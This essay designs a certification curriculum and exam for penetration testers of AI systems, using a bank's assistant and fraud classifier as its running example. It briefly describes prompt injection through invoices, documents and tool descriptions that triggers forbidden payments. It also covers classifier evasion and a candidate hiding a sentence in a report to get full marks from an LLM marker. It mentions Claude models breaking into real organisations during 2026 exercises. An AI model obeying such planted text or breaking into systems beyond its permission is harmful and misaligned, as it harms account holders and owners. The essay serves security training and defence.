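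The bank should rerun the attacks whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or the filters, and also on a schedule in case the supplier makes an unannounced change. Software can do much of this. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a free scanner, built on Garak, that runs scheduled scans and reports attack success rates. The scanner comes with 179 general-purpose tests from its community, so the bank would have to add its own invoice and a check of the ledger.

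Each rerun should include some legitimate invoices to check that the assistant still handles them. Rerunning old attacks won't reveal new weaknesses, so after a major change the bank needs a tester to write new attacks for the current system.

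## Building the curriculum and its exam

The bank would currently want two testers with different credentials, an OSAI holder for its assistant and a COAE holder for its fraud classifier. Someone designing one credential for the whole job should start with what testers do, because a list of known attacks would leave out scoping and reporting and wouldn't show how much of the exam to give each attack.

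### From testers' tasks to exam weights

A *job-task analysis* is a study of the tasks in a job and how much each one matters. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes a common version in which a group of experts lists the tasks, then a representative sample of practitioners rates each one, for example on importance and frequency. Assessment Systems' *What is Job Task Analysis?* gives a small example with 20 tasks in four areas. The ratings inform the exam's content but don't dictate it, because no exam can test every task that matters.

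The next table uses invented ratings to illustrate the method. Each task gets one score from 1 to 5 for how often testers do it and another for how much harm would follow if they did it badly. A task's weight is the product of its two scores divided by the sum of these products across all tasks, which is 116.

| Task | Frequency | Consequence | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope and map the system | 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
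| Check where models, data and packages came from | 3 | 4 | 12 | 10% |
| Test the ordinary software around the models | 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Evade classifiers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7% |
| Attack language models and agents with hostile text | 5 | 5 | 25 | 22% |
| Look for leaks of parameters and private data | 4 | 4 | 16 | 14% |
| Measure and report the results | 5 | 3 | 15 | 13% |

A 7% weight for evasion looks too low for a bank that relies on a fraud classifier. The weight is low because these imaginary testers rarely attack classifiers, and real testers might well report the same. But that may be because nobody taught them how, or because clients don't know to ask. In that case, a survey of current practice would carry today's gap into the new exam. Classifiers are widespread in industry, so the designers should ask clients what systems they own as well as asking testers what they do. Raising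 the frequency of evasion from 2 to 4 would give it a weight of 13%.

The formula matters too. The US Department of Defense's *Generating Weights for Certification Objectives Listed in Certification Blueprint* (2015) has 5 to 10 experts rate importance alone, from 1 to 5. Each objective then gets a score, which the designers convert into a percentage of the total:

score = (share of ratings that are 3 or more) × (mean rating) × (3 − standard deviation)

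Suppose three of five experts work on classifiers and rate evasion 5, while the other two test only chatbots and rate it 1. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 2.19, so the score is 0.6 × 3.4 × 0.81, or 1.65. If all five had given lukewarm ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the mean would still be 3.4, but the score would be 8.34, about five times as high.

Penalising disagreement makes sense if experts disagree because some of them misunderstood the objective. In AI testing, they may disagree just because they specialise in different areas, and the formula would then give less weight to the topics that only specialists know. The experts review the weights at the end of the procedure, so they have a chance to notice this.

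Task lists can also miss the thinking that connects tasks, because they break work into small observable pieces. Margolis and colleagues think a grid of work settings and competencies probably suits complex professions better. For AI testing, the rows could be classifiers, chat assistants and agents, and the columns could be mapping, attacking, measuring and explaining. An empty cell would mean that the exam leaves out a skill in one setting, such as measuring an attack on a classifier.

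Existing credentials weight topics very differently from the table, though points and lesson counts are only roughly comparable. Evasion modules make up 27% of the sections on COAE's preparatory path, nearly four times their illustrative weight in the table, while the prompt-injection module makes up 5%. OSAI awards 25 of its 100 points for traditional machines and the domain controller, fairly close to the table's 17% for ordinary software. The table gives 30% of the marks to agreeing a scope and reporting. OSAI gives neither task separate points, although a poor report can lose points earned elsewhere.

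### What to teach, and in what order

The course below is for students who can already test websites and networks. The hours are estimates and would need testing in a pilot course.

| Stage | Hours | What the student must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional testing | Assumed | Find and report a missing access check in the payment tool |
| Machine-learning foundations | 20 | Train a small fraud classifier, explain its errors and compute a gradient with respect to a payment |
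| Scope and supply chain | 12 | Write a scope that another tester could follow, and a provenance record that admits what is unknown |
| Classifiers | 25 | Get an agreed number of thefts past a classifier, changing only what a thief controls |
| Language models and agents | 30 | Cause a forbidden payment in a test copy and prove it from the ledger |
| Parameters and private data | 18 | Pick out the real leak among several suspicious replies and trace its source |
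| Measurement and reporting | 10 | Measure an attack on fresh runs, then retest it after a repair |
| Full practice test | 15 | Test an unfamiliar system containing both kinds of model and report to its owner |

The curriculum totals 130 hours, while OffSec estimates 50 to 100 hours for OSAI, which doesn't teach classifier evasion. Teaching hours don't need to match exam weights. Classifiers take up 19% of the hours because the mathematics is slow to learn, and both reviewers of COAE's path struggled with it.

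At the shorter end, Graduate School USA's *Applied AI Security Certificate Program* has 12 hours on securing AI systems, 12 on red teaming and 8 on monitoring. The red-teaming course also covers assurance cases, model documentation and remediation, which can't leave much time for practising attacks. Its topic on deciding when a finding has become an incident would be a good addition to the longer course. A tester who discovers that somebody has already planted hostile text in the bank's document store needs to tell the bank immediately instead of saving it for the report.

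### How this compares with OWASP's guides

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and how the system behaves in use. The proposed course covers the last of these least. OWASP (2025) recommends testing whether people trust the AI too readily and what goes wrong when work passes between the AI and a human. At the bank, a tester could check whether fraud analysts ever overrule the classifier or approve whatever it passes.

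The course's stage on agents should also include two more of OWASP's 12 tasks for agents. One is exhausting resources, which can include running up the owner's bill with expensive requests. The other is checking whether anyone can trace an agent's action to its cause. An exam task could be to work out from the bank's logs which document triggered a payment. If the logs don't contain enough information to tell, candidates should report that as a finding.

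The guide also covers bias, toxicity and misinformation, and it lists social science and ethics among a team's essential competencies. The course leaves these out because it trains security testers. The credential should therefore be called a penetration-testing certification, since "red team" would suggest that the exam covers these topics too.

OWASP's AI Testing Guide is a checklist of individual tests. Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* lists 32: 14 for applications, 7 for models, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. About ten mainly concern quality, fairness or consent. Evasion is only one of the 32, but that is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves, because one test may take an hour and another a week. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, so an exam tied to its numbering might soon need revising.

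The closest match to the course is a newer eight-phase manual, which OWASP announces in *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes it in more detail. The phases run from scoping and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation, in much the same order as the course. The manual also pairs each confirmed attack with something defenders can use to detect it. The exam could do the same by asking a candidate whose invoice triggers a payment to also write the alert that would have caught it. OWASP opened the manual for public comment in mid-2026, so it may change.

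The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends that the main methodology for testing agents be a dedicated guide written with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It also advises testers to decide their minimum coverage in advance and to report any kind of threat they didn't test for. An examiner can easily award marks for that, and it discourages candidates from implying that they checked everything.

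### Choosing the form of the exam

Margolis and colleagues stress that an exam needs a clear published purpose, so that candidates and employers know what is in scope. Most of the other decisions follow from this purpose, which for this credential could be: "Holders can test an application that combines AI models with ordinary software, and can show its owner what an attacker could make it do."

It seems better for the new exam to lead to a separate credential, with a conventional one as a prerequisite, than to be an extra module on an existing certification such as OSCP+. CREST made a similar choice for firms. With a module, testers would pay for one credential, and the issuer wouldn't have to examine conventional skills again. But AI attacks change faster than attacks on Windows networks, so the AI part needs its own expiry date.

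Separate tracks for classifiers and language models would suit the many testers who will only work with one of them. They would also prevent the disagreement problem in the Department of Defense's formula, because experts would rate only the track they know. But attackers can combine the two, for example by using a hostile invoice to request a payment that the fraud classifier tends to pass. Each track would also have few candidates, so it would take longer to learn whether the exam works. A reasonable compromise is a common part that includes one such combined attack, followed by a track named on the certificate, so that the bank could see when a holder had qualified only in language models.

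Practical tasks are closer to the job than multiple-choice questions, but an exam has room for only a few. OSAI has five AI targets, so a candidate's result depends partly on whether those five suit them. A written exam can sample 60 topics in an hour or two. Margolis and colleagues call the early results from newer, more realistic tasks encouraging, but want more evidence that such tasks are better than well-written multiple-choice questions.

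Much of the evidence behind that caution comes from medicine, where exams mostly test judgement about what to do. A penetration tester also has to make the attack work. PenTest+ shows the limits of asking people only to explain prompt injection. The best design is probably a short written paper that tests breadth and a longer practical that carries most of the marks. CREST's 2023 web syllabus for its higher-level CCT uses this combination.

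White-box tasks take more preparation because candidates need a model's weights, its code and enough computing power to run both. They are still worth including in the classifier track because the exam couldn't otherwise check whether candidates can use gradients. They should be optional for language models because clients usually rent those.

The exam should set a minimum score for each area, as CREST does for the infrastructure and web halves of its CRT. If the only requirement were 75% overall, a candidate could skip evasion (7%) and leaks (14%) and still pass with 79%.

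Time limits can also make an exam test stamina. OffSec lets candidates eat and take breaks during OSAI's 24 hours, but the format still favours people who can work through most of a night. The job doesn't require much stamina, since a real test of the bank's assistant would take days. Margolis and colleagues point out that unintended influences on performance make a score less meaningful, and that it can be harder to accommodate candidates with disabilities in exams built on realistic simulation. Holding the exam over two six-hour days would reduce both problems.

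### Marking attacks that don't always work

Two equally good candidates can send the same attack to the same language model and get different results. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and each candidate has time for 20 tries. About 12% of them will fail every time. If candidates must succeed on three targets like this to pass the exam, about 32% will fail through bad luck alone.

The exam should separate finding an attack from proving that it works. The candidate submits the attack, and the examiner's software runs it 100 times on fresh copies of the target. If passing requires at least 5 successes, an attack that works 10% of the time has about a 98% chance of passing, and one that works 1% of the time has about a 1 in 300 chance. The examiner could instead make the model much more predictable by setting its temperature to zero, but then candidates wouldn't have to measure a success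 rate, which is part of the job.

Retakes give weak candidates more chances to pass by luck. A candidate with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. An issuer that allows unlimited retakes therefore needs a more accurate exam than one that allows only a few. Each retake should also use a new target.

If a target is built on a supplier's hosted model, the supplier can also change the model between sittings, so candidates in March may face a much easier target than candidates in May. The examiner can prevent this by running an openly available model on its own servers and keeping the version fixed for each edition of the exam. That model will usually be weaker than the ones clients rent, so the course should include practice on a current hosted model. The examiner should also rerun a few reference attacks before every sitting to check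 that nothing else has changed.

Software should check the outcome of an attack wherever possible, as in a real test, and people should mark the written report. If a language model helps them mark it, the examiner has to treat the report as hostile text, because a candidate could hide a sentence in it asking the model for full marks.

Exam leaks are an old problem. Margolis and colleagues describe a case in which a proctor caught an employee of a US bar-exam preparation company trying to take questions out on scratch paper. The investigation that followed uncovered about 100 stolen questions. An AI exam can also leak when a candidate pastes its targets into an outside chatbot, because the chatbot's supplier then has them.

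Software can help by generating a new version of the target for each candidate. Automated generators produce hundreds or thousands of written questions in seconds, but Margolis and colleagues found few, if any, published results showing that high-stakes exams can use these questions without careful selection and editing. They also found little evidence to rule out that seeing one generated question helps with the next. If only the customers' names changed between AI targets, anyone who had read that the trick was to put hostile text in a payment reference could solve every version. The examiner has to vary the route as well, so that one candidate needs the payment reference, another a planted document and another the description of a tool.

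### When an AI agent could sit the exam

Agents can already do some of these tasks unaided. The Claude models that broke into real organisations in 2026 were working on exercises much like many practical exams, and language models have also broken some published defences for classifiers. But the break-ins were rare among many test runs, so they don't show how likely an agent is to pass a particular exam.

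Because AI agents improve quickly, the issuer should give each new edition of the whole exam to several current agents before it goes live, with no human help beyond the instructions candidates receive, and publish their scores. If the pass mark is 75 and an agent scores 40 by itself, candidates who use it still have to contribute work of their own to pass. If the agent scores 80, a pass shows little more than that the candidate had access to it.

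If the exam banned AI and the proctor could enforce the ban, a pass would still show the candidate's own skill, but the exam would be less like the job. OffSec instead expects OSAI candidates to direct an AI in analysing targets, adapting attacks and troubleshooting failures. Testers who lack these skills will probably become less employable, but employers also want to know whether a tester would notice when the AI is wrong.

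The exam could therefore have two sessions. In a short, proctored session without AI, candidates would interpret logs, correct a flawed scope and explain why a given attack failed. In the long session, they could use any tool. Afterwards, an examiner would pick two findings from the candidate's report and spend 20 minutes asking why they chose that channel, what they tried first, and which control should have stopped the attack. Interviews cost money, but they would be a cheap way to find people who can't explain their own report. Because examiners can be inconsistent, each interview should follow a fixed set of questions.

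### Do certificates predict good work?

The best evidence that an exam works would be that people who pass it later do the job better than people who fail. Margolis and colleagues call this the gold standard. Such evidence can't be collected for a compulsory licence, because nobody who fails may practise, but it can be for a voluntary certification like the ones for AI testing.

Medicine has the most developed research in their review. Board-certified specialists in internal medicine were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action. In a study of heart-attack patients, treatment by a certified internist or cardiologist was associated with 19% lower mortality. Another study found that patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on their certification exam had 17% higher odds of getting guideline-based diabetes care than patients whose doctors scored in the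 bottom quarter.

These are correlations. Doctors who seek certification may be more diligent to begin with, or work in better hospitals, and researchers can only partly adjust for that. Margolis and Lipner, who wrote the chapter, also have an interest in the answer, because Margolis works for the National Board of Medical Examiners and Lipner for the American Board of Internal Medicine, both of which run exams of this kind. They acknowledge the dispute over whether correlational studies are enough. Still, many studies across several specialties point in the same direction, which makes it fairly plausible that a well-built exam can identify better practitioners.

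It is much less clear that this carries over to penetration testing. Medical boards have had decades to refine their exams, and researchers can compare scores with deaths, prescriptions and disciplinary records. A bank whose tester missed a weakness may never find out, and if it does, it has good reasons not to disclose it. The AI credentials are also too new for anyone to have followed their holders for years. An employer should treat OSAI or COAE as evidence that somebody completed certain tasks under certain conditions, and judge the rest from past work.

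An issuer could study whether its exam scores predict how well people find weaknesses, without waiting years for the results. It already has the scores and contact details of everyone who took the exam, including those who failed. Six months after the exam, it could pay 80 of them to spend a week testing the same copy of a bank's system, with 30 weaknesses planted in it. People who didn't know the exam scores would count how many weaknesses each tester found. The study should also record each tester's years of experience. If experience predicted the results as well as the exam score did, employers could rely on CVs instead of paying for the exam.

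### The sceptics' case

One of sceptics' two strong objections to these credentials is that the knowledge goes out of date. Many of the best attacks of 2025 no longer worked on Claude models a year later. Someone who earned a three-year certificate in 2023 could have kept it until 2026 without ever hearing of MCP, which came out in 2024.

Much of an AI tester's knowledge ages slowly, however. The gradient attacks date from 2014 and 2017, access control is older still, and the arithmetic for deciding how many tries are enough won't change. The exam can give most of its marks to skills like these and treat particular jailbreaks or tool protocols as examples. The credential also needs renewal. Some medical boards now send doctors questions throughout the year, explain each answer immediately, and write new questions annually. For AI testers, a short practical task every year would keep the credential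 current better than education credits. Margolis and colleagues warn that testing people at home like this makes cheating harder to prevent, so it should supplement periodic proctored exams rather than replace them.

Some evidence also suggests that renewal does more than raise money for the issuer, though it comes from medicine and may not apply to penetration testing. After a policy change, researchers compared US doctors who had to maintain their certification with similar doctors who didn't. The first group's care cost $167 less per Medicare patient each year, with no loss of quality. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation because the policy determined which group each doctor was in.

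The other objection is that most issuers sell both the course and the exam. An issuer that fails too many of its own students may lose customers, and one that examines only what it teaches will make its course look excellent. Margolis and colleagues describe the same suspicion of professional schools, which critics accuse of keeping weak students for their fees. The usual answer is an independent exam, but independent examiners are also distrusted, because practitioners who control entry to a profession can use that control to keep competitors out, as medieval guilds did. That could happen here if employers required an expensive certificate and so excluded good self-taught testers.

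A published blueprint helps with part of this. Questionmark's *Job Practice Task Competency Analysis* (2021) cites a US accreditation standard, from the NCCA, that requires a certification programme to carry out a job analysis and publish a summary. If OffSec or Hack The Box published a blueprint, the bank could see whether evasion carries 27% of the marks, 7% or none. But the exam could still be easy. Trainers could also use the blueprint to decide what to skip, and a course that follows it too closely may neglect everything else.

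Independent assessment deals with the conflict more directly. An outside body could write the exam while several companies competed to teach for it, or an accreditor could inspect the issuer under ISO/IEC 17024. Both would add cost, and an outside body with few AI specialists might write a worse exam than OffSec would. While the field is small, a cheaper option is for the issuer to let anyone take the exam without buying the course and publish separate pass rates for people who did and didn't take the course. If testers with years of experience attacking AI systems kept failing while beginners who had just taken the course passed, employers would know that the exam was measuring knowledge of the course rather than skill.
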